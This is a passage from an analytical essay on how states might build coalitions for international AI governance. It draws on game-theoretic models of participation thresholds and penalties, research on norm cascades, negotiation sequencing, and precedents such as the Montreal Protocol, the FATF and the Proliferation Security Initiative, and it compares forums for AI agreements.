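A minimum participation clause delays an agreement until a stated number of states has joined. Suppose the twenty states set that number at ten and keep the penalties. Until the tenth state signs, no state has to restrain its developers and no outsider faces a penalty. If fewer than nine others sign, a state loses nothing by signing, because the agreement never takes effect. If exactly nine others sign, the state's signature brings the agreement into force, and the state gets 4.5 instead of 0. If ten or more others sign, the state does better as a member than as an outsider facing penalties. Signing is never the worse choice, so the core may not have to pay anyone to join.

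If the threshold were eight, the agreement could start with eight members and then stop growing, since a ninth state would get 4 outside and 3.5 inside. If the threshold were all twenty states and there were no penalties, the last state would have a reason to hold out. Everyone would lose 14.5 if the clause stood, but the other nineteen could get 13.5 each by changing the clause and going ahead, and the state that refused would then get 19. With a threshold of ten and penalties, a state has nothing to gain by holding out, because if the other nine lost patience and went ahead, the tenth would get 4.5 whether it joined or not.

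Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of trade sanctions may be enough to sustain full cooperation if a minimum participation clause coordinates the governments. In that case, they never have to restrict trade. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* attributes the success of treaties on the ozone layer and ship pollution to a similar effect, in which each new member increases the pressure on countries that have not joined.

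Minimum participation clauses usually seem to help states coordinate but do little to deter free-riding. Barrett infers this from his observation that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires.

### Penalties that members might not impose

Restricting trade or withholding technology usually hurts the state that does it as well. Suppose each member loses 0.1 for every outsider it penalises. In a core of six, each member penalises fourteen outsiders and loses 1.4, which is more than its gain of 0.5. The core now needs seven states to be viable, and joining becomes worthwhile only once it has eleven members. To grow from seven to eleven, the core would have to pay the newcomers 5.2 in total, compared with only 1.5 to grow from seven to nine when members lost nothing by penalising outsiders.

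Outsiders may also doubt that members will impose the penalty, because they can see that each member that penalises a state after it has refused to join loses 0.1 and may get nothing in return. If nobody expects a penalty, the coalition is back to six. Even if members lost nothing by penalising, outsiders who thought a penalty as likely as not would gain from joining only once nineteen states were in, so only the last state would join unprompted. If they put the chance below about 47 percent, even that state would stay out.

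Barrett's 1999 article adds that harsher penalties tend to cost more to impose, which makes them harder to believe, yet the issues with the largest gains from cooperation are the ones that need them. The ozone treaty's threat to restrict trade with nonmembers was believable mainly because members worried that production would move to those countries, so they had their own reasons to carry it out. An AI coalition could look for penalties that its members also have their own reasons to impose. For example, a government that refuses to buy untested models because it fears for its own security may be easier to believe than one that threatens a tariff.

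The effect of a penalty also depends on how much the states differ. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a world with two groups of countries to study whether the threat of an embargo would bring every country into a climate agreement. Depending on how the groups differed, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat would have held the agreement together if it had been credible, and in some of those, payments between members made it credible.

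Penalties can also be unfair. Outsiders in the twenty-state example benefit from the members' restraint, so even after the penalty they are better off than if nobody cooperated. A poor country that hardly uses AI might get no such benefit, and a core of six would then leave it 3 worse off. Barrett considers sanctions acceptable only against free-riders, and therefore thinks that penalties often have to come with compensation.

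### How norms spread among states

Governments also do things because other governments expect them to. A norm, in the usual definition, is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as "democracy" or "responsible nuclear power". Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners persuade a number of governments to adopt it. In the second, which they call a norm cascade, other governments follow quickly, partly because of diplomatic pressure and partly because their leaders want to seem legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

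Their longest example is women's suffrage. It took from 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but afterwards some did so with no domestic pressure.

In 1930, twenty states were about a third of all states. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and they find a similar share in the campaign to ban landmines. A third of the UN's 193 members would be 65 governments, about three times the number that called for stronger oversight of frontier AI in September 2026.

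They present that figure as a rough observation and say that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when one will. Their main examples are campaigns that succeeded, which can't show how many others reached a third and then stalled. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* also describes such change as hard to predict, and notes that moving early often leaves people worse off, even when others share their reasons to change.

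It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. For example, a country that makes or uses landmines is critical to a ban. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. They do not think every critical state has to agree, since the landmine norm spread without the United States. But the United States and China are critical in the first sense to a limit on frontier training, so that norm could spread through most of the world and still not achieve its purpose.

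Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that campaigns for a norm do well when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and the link between cause and harm is short. Loss of control over AI fits poorly, because it could harm everyone and the chain of events leading to that harm is long and disputed. Misuse with identifiable victims might be a better subject for a first norm.

Cascades offer some hope, more than the twenty-state arithmetic does, because a government that cares about its reputation may join even against its material interests. But concern for reputation probably works best on governments when signing requires little of them. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately measure whether a norm exists separately from whether states obey it. An AI coalition should likewise check whether its members comply before it treats their signatures as evidence of restraint.

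### Evidence from an experiment on conventions

Earlier estimates of the critical mass for changing a convention came from theory and observation, and ranged from 10 to 40 percent of a population. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested for a critical mass by experiment. They recruited 194 people online and split them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know the group's size and saw only their own and their partner's choices. Every group soon settled on a single name.

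The experimenters then added people told to keep using a different name, whatever the others did. This committed minority made up less than 25 percent of five groups and between 25 and 31 percent of the other five. The smaller minorities all failed, and by the last round only 6 percent of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. All the larger minorities won over a majority. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent persuaded between 72 and 100 percent of the others, and the one at 31 percent persuaded everybody. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

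The experiment by Centola and colleagues is good evidence that tipping points exist, but much weaker evidence of where they are in other settings. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent threshold is not universal. In their model, it depends partly on how many past meetings people take into account, and a smaller minority is enough when people have shorter memories. They also accept that emotional attachment to an old convention could make people resist change more than their participants did.

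The experiment is even weaker evidence about governments. The participants were anonymous, had equal influence and could switch names in seconds, risking only their next payment. Governments know one another, differ greatly in power and may need years to get a treaty through a parliament. The committed minority also had instructions to persist, whereas a government can lose an election or accept a better offer.

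The most important difference is the type of problem. Everyone in the experiment wanted to match their partner, and nobody could gain by pretending to adopt the new name. The closest AI equivalent is agreement on a common test format or a shared vocabulary for incidents, where a determined minority could plausibly change what everyone uses. A state considering restraint that requires sacrifice is more like the seventh state in Barrett's model, which understands what the others are doing and prefers to leave it to them.

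### Whether to start small

Even if a small core can grow, it may not be the right group to write the rules. The usual argument for letting a small core write them is that broad agreements tend to be shallow, requiring little of their members, because each additional government in the negotiations may want weaker terms.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group can greatly reduce this trade-off by admitting members in sequence. Suppose six of the twenty states want developers to report serious incidents within three days, and the other fourteen prefer thirty. If all twenty negotiate by consensus, they will probably settle on a deadline close to thirty days. If the six agree on three days first, and nobody can change the rule without their consent, each later state has to choose between accepting three days and staying out.

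Downs and colleagues assessed their argument against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. That is a reasonable range of cases, but the EU could offer new members a very large market, and an AI coalition may have nothing comparable to offer. Without something that outsiders want, a core group could keep its strict rules and never grow.

Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that this trade-off arises when every member has to adopt the same policy. If an agreement can set different obligations for different members, it can admit a less ambitious state without weakening anyone else's duties. For example, the twenty states could require those with frontier developers to report incidents within three days and the rest within thirty. Different deadlines seem sensible for incident reporting, where a late report is better than none. Different limits on dangerous training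 would work badly, because everyone's safety would depend on the loosest limit given to any capable developer.

Barrett sees a case for broad but shallow treaties where wider participation lowers the total cost of reaching a goal, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions. But he warns that full membership doesn't prove a treaty has succeeded, because every member may still free-ride by doing too little. In the model Stone, Slantchev and London present in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, a treaty's breadth and depth both depend on the states' circumstances, so the best design for one coalition may be wrong for another.

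Another objection to small cores is that their rules may put latecomers off, either because the rules don't suit a government's institutions or because it resents having had no say in them. If this lowered the value of joining by 1 for every latecomer in the twenty-state example, joining would be worthwhile only with at least twelve members, instead of ten. Schelling made a related point about helmets. A player who chooses to wear one may look timid, but a player whose league requires it doesn't, so how a rule is adopted can change its value to the people it covers.

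It is hard to say how large this effect is for AI. The 49 governments in the friends group of the G7's code of conduct supported a text that others had written, but this required very little of them, so a more demanding rule would be a better test.

How much a core group should let later members change its rules probably depends on the type of problem. A core developing common test methods has good reason to let latecomers amend them, since the methods become more useful as more people use them. A core agreeing on burdensome restraints should be more careful. It could settle the main obligation first and let newcomers negotiate only their timetable and the help they receive, because a government that would have weakened the rule as a founder may accept it later in return for assistance.

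## Whom to approach first and what terms to offer

A government that knows which states it needs must then decide which to approach first and what terms to offer them. The two decisions affect each other, because an early member can raise or lower the offer's appeal to states approached later.

### Working backwards from the hardest party

James Sebenius, a professor at Harvard Business School, recommends "backward mapping" for deciding whom to approach first. Many organisers begin with their friends, which he thinks is an unreliable rule. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers* adapts an article in which he describes the method. Organisers list everyone who is or could be involved, what each wants, and what each will do if there is no deal. They estimate how hard each party would be to win over and how much its agreement is worth, and note who influences whom,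 who defers to whom and who owes whom a favour.

They then pick the party that is hardest to persuade among those the deal needs, and ask which earlier agreements, and with whom, would make it most likely to accept. They repeat this for the hardest party at that earlier stage, and continue until they reach someone they can call now. Project managers plan similarly, starting from the finished project and working back to today's tasks.

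Sebenius's example is the coalition formed against Iraq after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Israel seemed to be the strongest American ally in the region, but its formal membership might have kept many Arab states out. The United States therefore left Israel out of the formal coalition, relied on its tacit support and started its negotiations elsewhere. An AI coalition could have a similar problem with a government that others regard as a proxy for Washington or Beijing.

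The method depends on the accuracy of the organisers' information. Governments have reasons to hide what they would accept, and an election can replace a government in the middle of the chain before the talks reach the last one.

### Allies first, or the hardest party first

Starting with allies still has advantages. They can agree quickly and point out mistakes in the draft, and their signatures show that the plan is serious. But if the party hardest to persuade is approached last, it knows that everyone is waiting for it and can demand large concessions. It may also reject a text it had no part in writing.

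Organisers who first approach the party that is hardest to persuade find out early whether the plan can work, and that party's agreement may bring in many others. But the party may weaken the text until little is left, or its refusal may become public and discourage the rest.

Münster and Reisinger (2026), in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, use a mathematical model in which an organiser bargains in turn with two parties. The parties differ only in bargaining strength, meaning how likely each is to make the take-it-or-leave-it offer. The total gain is largest if the organiser starts with the stronger party. The organiser keeps only part of the second deal's value, so the organiser and the first party give too little weight to how their deal affects the second. This distortion is smaller if the second party is weak, because the organiser then keeps more of that value.

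The organiser itself can gain from the opposite order. If each party benefits from the other's deal, the first party will accept worse terms because it expects to benefit from the second party's deal. The organiser can obtain those terms only when it is the one making the offer. That happens more often with a weak party, so the organiser often prefers to start with the weaker one. If each party loses from the other's deal, the organiser does better to start with the stronger one.

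Members of an agreement to share warnings about cyberattacks benefit each other, so the organiser could start with partners that are easy to persuade. If a coalition plans to give preferred suppliers access to its members' markets, each supplier loses when a competitor gets the same access, so the organiser should probably approach the strongest supplier first. In the model, however, the organiser can settle everything with money and deals are never reopened, and governments can seldom count on either.

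### A hypothetical example

Suppose Canada wants frontier developers to warn all member governments within three days of a serious incident. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The agreement can't work without the United States, whose government dislikes mandatory rules. The Canadians think a direct request to Washington has a 10 percent chance of success.

Working backwards, they conclude that the American developers could improve those odds by telling their government that they would prefer one form to several. The developers would first want to know that the European Commission will accept the form for their incident reports under the EU AI Act. The Commission is most likely to listen to a member state with experience of such reports, say the Netherlands, so Canada would call the Dutch first.

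Suppose the Dutch have a 90 percent chance of agreeing. Suppose also that, once the party before them has agreed, the chances are 80 percent for the Commission, 70 percent for the developers and 60 percent for Washington. The whole chain then succeeds about 30 percent of the time, three times as often as the direct request. But if the Commission would agree 75 percent of the time without Dutch help, Canada should skip the Netherlands, because the shorter chain succeeds 31.5 percent of the time. If Washington would accept a direct request 35 percent of the time, Canada should ask Washington directly instead of building a chain.

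An allies-first plan might start with Norway and New Zealand. Both could sign within weeks, but if neither can influence the developers or Washington, the chance of American agreement is still 10 percent.

### Matching the terms to the reason for staying out

The right offer depends on why a state hesitates. A state that would rather free-ride needs a members-only benefit or a penalty for staying out. One that supports the aim but can't afford the work needs money or technology, and one that lacks trained staff may only need a longer deadline. If a state fears being the only one to act, a participation threshold may be enough. Misjudging the reason can do harm. Paying a free-rider leads others to hold out for payment too, and penalising a poor state for something it can't do makes it poorer without making it more able to comply.

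Organisers also have to compete with other coalitions. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, under the American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). A government that wants to stay on good terms with that group may hesitate to join a coalition that proposes stricter rules.

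### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus studied how large a penalty on non-members has to be. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes a club in which each member makes its polluters pay at least an agreed price for emitting carbon dioxide, such as $25 a ton. Members also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus calculated what the United States would gain or lose by joining, in billions of 2011 dollars.

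| | Joins, no tariff | Stays out, no tariff | Joins, 4% tariff | Stays out, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect on trade | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Net result | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States gets most of the climate benefit whether or not it joins, so without a tariff it is $8.2 billion better off staying out. A 4 percent tariff makes it $44.1 billion better off joining.

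Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. With a carbon price of $25 or less, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every region in. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and a club with few members could not impose much of a penalty. An AI coalition that asks for more than its penalties can support could likewise end up with less restraint than if it had asked for less.

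Nordhaus had good data on trade and emissions, but nobody has comparable figures for the costs and benefits of AI rules. He also says that a club works only if it can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply. An AI club without the United States would have to penalise the country whose chips and models its members use, which would be expensive. His model also doesn't include a catastrophic threshold, beyond which damage becomes unlimited. Some of the worst fears about AI involve such damage, which he notes raises different design problems.

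### Agreements that start weak

Penalties matter less if some states would act anyway and make it easier for others to follow. *Catalytic cooperation* (Hale, 2018) argues that climate policy often works like this. In Hale's model, a state acts when v + b > c, where v is the value it places on the collective result, b is its private benefit from acting and c is its cost. A city that replaces coal, for example, gets cleaner air whatever other cities do. These three quantities differ widely between states, so a few will act first. Their action can then lower c and raise v and b for the rest.

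Hale's main example is wind power. Between 1970 and 2000, California spent $986 million on research and subsidies, Denmark $709 million and Germany $1.9 billion. The cost of wind power fell by 85 percent over that period, and places with much less interest in climate policy, such as Texas, later installed more wind power than the pioneers.

An invented example shows how such a chain can start and stall. Suppose that running a safety-testing programme costs the first state 5, and that each state that runs one lowers the cost by 1 for the next. Five states would get benefits of 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 from running one. The first state starts, the cost falls to 4, the second follows, and eventually all five run the programme. If the third state's benefit were only 2.5, the chain would stop after two states, because the cost would still be 3. A payment of slightly more than 0.5 to the third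 state would restart it and bring in the last two as well. Organisers who want to build on early action should therefore spend their money on the states that are almost willing to follow.

Hale sees the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as an attempt to use this process. Countries make their own pledges, review them together and are supposed to strengthen them every five years. Nothing forces a reluctant government to continue, and the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving. Hale accepts that some governments value the result so little that almost no amount of action by others would persuade them to act. He adds that early action by small states brings no wider benefit if the problem improves only after many have contributed.

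Shared tests and reporting software for AI could become cheaper as more developers use them, so an agreement on them can start with weak obligations. Such obligations are poorly suited to restraint in training, because a developer who holds back, like a whaler in Schelling's example, leaves the gains to competitors.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol combined most of these terms in one treaty. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which damage the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The treaty text, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required parties to cap their consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from 1989, at 80% of that level from July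 1993 and at 50% from July 1998.

| Term | Rule in the 1987 text | Effect on a state's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 | Nobody has to cut while most large consumers stay out |
| Imports | A ban on buying the chemicals from non-parties within a year, and later on listed products that contain them | Producers that stay out lose customers |
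| Exports | From 1993, exports to non-parties count as the exporter's own consumption | Supplying an outsider uses up the seller's allowance |
| Grace period | Ten extra years for developing countries that use less than 0.3 kg per person | Poorer countries can join without cutting at once |
| Late entry | Latecomers must immediately meet the obligations then in force | Waiting does not buy easier terms |

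The treaty met the threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified it. The Community and seven of its members deposited their ratifications on the same day, two weeks before the treaty took effect.

An AI agreement could set its threshold by computing power instead of consumption, but a two-thirds threshold would let the United States (with about 75 percent) and ten small states bring the agreement into force without China (with about 15 percent). Organisers who consider both powers necessary would need to set the threshold above 85 percent or name both countries as required parties.

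Under an exemption to the trade limits, parties could allow imports from a state that had not joined if they found that it was fully complying with the limits and had submitted data to show it. The penalty was therefore aimed at states that didn't comply, whatever their reasons for not signing. An AI coalition could use the same rule for a government that enforces the coalition's standards but can't get a treaty through parliament.

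Another clause shows the limit of this approach. It required the parties to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, since it is very hard to tell from a finished circuit board whether CFCs were used to clean it. A coalition that tried to keep out software written with a prohibited AI model would have the same difficulty, and open-weight models don't pass through customs.

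The grace period was not enough to bring in the largest developing countries. The 1987 text promised only to "facilitate" aid, and the European Community declared in 1989 that it would pay no more than administrative costs. Neither China nor India appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's list of parties and signatories from early 1990. At a meeting in London that June, the parties agreed to set up what became the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for three years, and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London amendment entered into force in August 1992, according to the United Nations handbook on the protocol.

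The Multilateral Fund is probably the easiest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy for AI, because many governments have asked for help with computing power and training. But donors would need to tie the money to a specific obligation. The Fund could pay to convert a particular factory away from ozone-depleting chemicals, while general support for a country's AI industry might not improve safety.

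### Why the chemical companies changed their position

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and argued for years that the evidence against them was too weak to justify further regulation. In 1986, the American industry's main lobby group accepted international limits on the growth of production, because the companies feared that the United States would otherwise regulate only them and leave the market to their European competitors. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont, which also expected to sell the replacements, said that it would stop making CFCs.

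Some accounts say the companies played a large part in the treaty's success. The Stimson Center says talks among a few countries and chemical companies prompted global action. ADST, which publishes oral histories of American diplomats, credits fair burden-sharing and the participation of industry representatives, which it contrasts with climate talks that included only government representatives.

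The leading AI companies are in some ways further along toward common limits than DuPont was in 1986, since OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly discussed them. Fear of uneven national rules could push other companies toward such limits too. But DuPont could expect to earn money from CFC substitutes, whereas a developer that holds back a more capable model gains only if customers or regulators reward the safer one.

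### Whether ozone was an easy case

Critics think there is little to learn from the protocol because the problem was unusually easy. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would have had a net gain of about $1.35 trillion from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. Later climate diplomacy supports the critics. According to OxPol, a politics blog at the University of Oxford, the diplomats who drafted the climate convention took their lessons from the ozone talks, and two troubled decades followed.

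Defenders reply that this mistakes a result of the treaty for its starting point. In 1987, industry had no substitutes for many uses of CFCs. DuPont had abandoned most of its research on them in the early 1980s, when it saw no market for a more expensive product. The treaty created that market by making CFCs scarce, and electronics companies then found ways to clean circuit boards without them. The first limits required only a 50 percent cut, and the parties moved to a full phase-out in 1990, once replacements looked realistic. The treaty already had provisions for such a change. It required regular scientific reviews, and if consensus failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the limits for everyone. Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, goes further and argues that the protocol could save the world again.

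The defenders seem right about substitutes, and their account is close to Hale's point that early action makes later action cheaper. Their answer on costs and benefits is weaker, because few governments have such a clear reason to act alone on AI. Frontier AI resembles ozone fairly well only in the number of producers. Scientists could also measure the harm from CFCs on the ground and by satellite, whereas governments still disagree about how likely loss of control is. Regular review and binding adjustment may therefore be better features to copy than the particular limits, because they let governments sign before agreeing on how serious the danger is.

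### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force grew from a small core without a treaty. G7 leaders set it up at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. In 1990 it issued forty recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. It had 28 members within a few years and 40 by the end of 2023, including Russia, which the others had suspended.

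More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the recommendations, including those in nine regional bodies built on the same pattern. Most of them are not members of the small core group, which therefore kept control of the rules.

The Financial Action Task Force was able to get governments to change their laws or practices by listing them as uncooperative. In June 2000 it named 15 countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands, and it added eight more in 2001. All 23 had changed enough to leave the list by October 2006. Russia became a member in 2003, eight months after it came off the list.

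The present system has two lists. Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and how well it applies them. If they find serious weaknesses and the country doesn't fix them in time, it goes on a "grey list" and agrees to a plan with deadlines. A much shorter "black list" is for the most serious cases, such as North Korea, against which the task force asks governments to take special precautions or countermeasures.

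Private banks impose much of the penalty. They examine customers from a listed country more closely, or drop them, because they fear fines from their own regulators. A listing therefore does little harm to the governments that make it, so the threat is easier to believe than the threat of a tariff, which hurts both sides. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Other troubles in the listed countries may account for some of this very large effect.

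The task force's own 2022 review found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still did poorly at preventing and punishing the crimes. Small financial centres have also complained that they had no seat in the body that judged them.

The closest equivalents to the banks in AI would be cloud providers, insurers and investors. If a coalition listed countries whose data centres rent out computing power without checking customers, these firms might demand higher prices there or leave. They would need a reason to act, such as the risk of legal liability at home. Banks everywhere have such a reason because they need access to dollars, which gives American regulators influence over them far outside the United States. A list would probably work on a small country that wants foreign data centres. It would have little effect on the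 United States or China, which have their own chips, capital and customers.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The Proliferation Security Initiative gathered members by asking for much less. In 2002, Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States found no legal ground for seizing the cargo and let the ship continue. The Arms Control Association's *PSI Celebrates 20 Years* lists this shipment among the incidents that led to the initiative, which President George W. Bush announced on 31 May 2003. Ten other countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Poland, helped write its principles, according to the association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*, and the eleven published them that September.

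Any state can join the Proliferation Security Initiative by endorsing its *Statement of Interdiction Principles*. Participants undertake not to carry weapons of mass destruction, or the missiles and materials for them, to or from states and groups "of proliferation concern". They also undertake to search suspect ships under their own flag, exchange information quickly and "seriously consider" letting other states board their ships. These commitments apply only as far as their national law permits. The statement names no target, and the participants involved in each case decide who is of concern, so a government can endorse it without publicly accusing a neighbour.

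By June 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had endorsed the principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*. The organisers were still recruiting in early 2024, two decades after the initiative began. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that the United States and Morocco brought 13 participants together in Marrakesh with 22 African countries that had not yet endorsed. Five of the 22 then signed up. The initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 names, including Yemen as well as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, where owners register a large share of the world's merchant ships. China, India, Indonesia and Russia are not on the list.

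Joining was worthwhile mainly because it required so little. A new endorser gives up no legal rights and gets contacts, training exercises and goodwill in Washington. The initiative has no secretariat, and a group of 21 participants plans the practical work. This lets a capable minority act while the other endorsers lend legitimacy and, in some cases, permission to board ships. But the number of endorsers is poor evidence of success. The Congressional Research Service notes that countries may participate to different extents, and governments keep many interceptions secret, so outsiders can't count the shipments the initiative has stopped.

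An AI version could be ready in months. A few governments with strong cyber agencies could write principles on warning one another about attacks and refusing to host stolen model weights. Any state could endorse the principles, while the founding governments did the operational work among themselves. They would have less to intercept than a navy does, because a thief can copy weights across several borders before anyone sends a warning. Smuggled AI chips are much more like the cargo a navy intercepts, since they travel in crates that a customs officer can open.

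## Comparing forums before choosing one

A coalition that knows whom it needs and what it can offer must still choose a forum. Forums differ in their members, voting rules and calendars, all of which affect the result of a negotiation. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes how governments have added AI to the agendas of existing bodies and created new forums for AI alone. He also cites a survey of 47 proposals for further institutions. Companies and other groups take part in many of these forums, but in Natorski's account states still make the decisions.

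### Six questions to ask of a forum

An organiser can compare forums by asking who sits in each one, who is missing, how it decides, what it can produce, what staff and expertise it has, and how long it takes.

Membership can rule out a forum immediately. If a limit on frontier training needs both the United States and China, the G7 cannot adopt an effective one by itself. Membership also does not guarantee attendance. In November 2025, President Trump announced that South Africa, a G20 member, would not be invited to the group's 2026 summit in Florida.

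The ministry that represents each government also matters. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor studied rules on who owns seeds and plant genes. Environment ministers freely discussed redistributing profits from these resources under the UN's biodiversity convention, while trade ministers from the same governments had barely begun to review the patent rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Security and trade officials may likewise respond differently to the same AI proposal.

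A forum's decision rule determines who can block an agreement. A veto matters little if it belongs to a state whose consent the coalition needs anyway, but it is a serious drawback if the coalition could do without that state. What the forum produces also has to suit the problem, and a declaration is probably too weak for a limit that members are tempted to break. Missing expertise is easier to fix, because one forum can borrow it from another. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) note in *Global AI governance* that the G20 delegated parts of international tax policy to the OECD.

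| Forum | Who sits in it | Who is missing | How it decides | What it can produce | Staff and expertise | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Companies, except as guests | Majority, or two-thirds on important questions; often consensus | Recommendations, and treaties that states may ratify | UN Secretariat and a 40-member scientific panel on AI | Months for a resolution, years for a treaty |
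| UN Security Council | The US, China, Russia, Britain, France and ten elected members | The other 178 UN members | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Decisions that bind all UN members | UN Secretariat, with no AI staff of the Council's own | Days in an emergency, or never if a permanent member objects |
| G7 with the OECD | Seven rich democracies and the EU; 38 countries in the OECD | China, India and most poorer countries | Consensus | Declarations, codes and reporting schemes | None at the G7; permanent analysts at the OECD | About six months for the 2023 code of conduct |
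| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, including the US, China and India | Most smaller states | Consensus | Declarations | No permanent staff | Usually one year-long presidency |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others can join its talks and treaties | China, India and Russia | Two-thirds of votes cast to adopt a treaty | Treaties that bind those who ratify, but not on national defence | Permanent staff, strongest in human rights law | About two years to negotiate its AI treaty, then ratification |
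| AI summit series | Governments and companies the host invites | Anyone the host leaves out | Each government chooses whether to sign | Declarations and company pledges | No permanent staff | Six to twelve months between the first four summits |
| Technical standards bodies | Mostly national standards bodies and company experts; 59 countries in the main ISO/IEC committee on AI | Countries and civil society groups with no experts to spare | Consensus where possible, then a vote | Voluntary standards, which laws can make compulsory | Deep technical expertise, much of it from industry | Often about three years |
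| US-China talks | Two governments | Everyone else | Both must agree | Anything from a hotline to a treaty | Each side's own agencies | Depends on relations between the leaders |

The hypothetical Canadian plan for three-day incident warnings needs the United States, the European Commission and the American developers. The G7 with the OECD suits it well, because the United States and the Commission both have seats in the G7 and the OECD already runs a reporting scheme for developers. The American veto adds no further obstacle, since the plan would fail without the United States in any forum.

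Adding China to the plan would rule out the G7. The Security Council can make binding decisions, and the United States and China are both permanent members. Their vetoes would again add no obstacle, since the plan already needs both countries to agree, but Russia, whose agreement the plan does not need, could also block it. Direct talks would avoid that problem but would leave out the Commission.

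If no existing forum fits, a coalition can create one. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, note that using an existing body saves the work of organising a new one, but its membership and habits are largely fixed. The United States faced this choice after it abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It first formed a partnership of six countries, found that too small, and in 2007 started a forum of sixteen large emitters.

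### Forum shopping in a regime complex

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, none of which outranks the others. A government that loses in one can therefore try again in another.

Plant genes show how this works. In 1983, developing countries used the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, where they held a majority, to declare all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States, whose companies wanted patents, preferred the trade talks that created the WTO, where it could link patents to the market access that developing countries wanted. Developing countries used the biodiversity talks to demand a share of the benefits. As Raustiala and Victor show, the biodiversity convention and the WTO ended up with rules that partly undercut each other, although they had broadly the same members.

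In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Meunier distinguish three strategies in such disputes. In forum shopping, a government picks the venue most likely to give it a favourable decision on a particular problem. In regime shifting, it moves an issue between venues to change the wider system of rules. In what Raustiala and Victor call "strategic inconsistency", it deliberately creates a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another, which gives it more freedom to choose which to follow.

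Overlap between forums has already helped an AI coalition get around a veto. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, which the United States blocked at the G7 in 2019. The sponsors took the negotiations to the OECD, and the panel began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 members that included the United States. But changing forums did not remove the disagreement behind the veto, and Roberts and colleagues find that the partnership made little progress towards agreement on meaningful governance.

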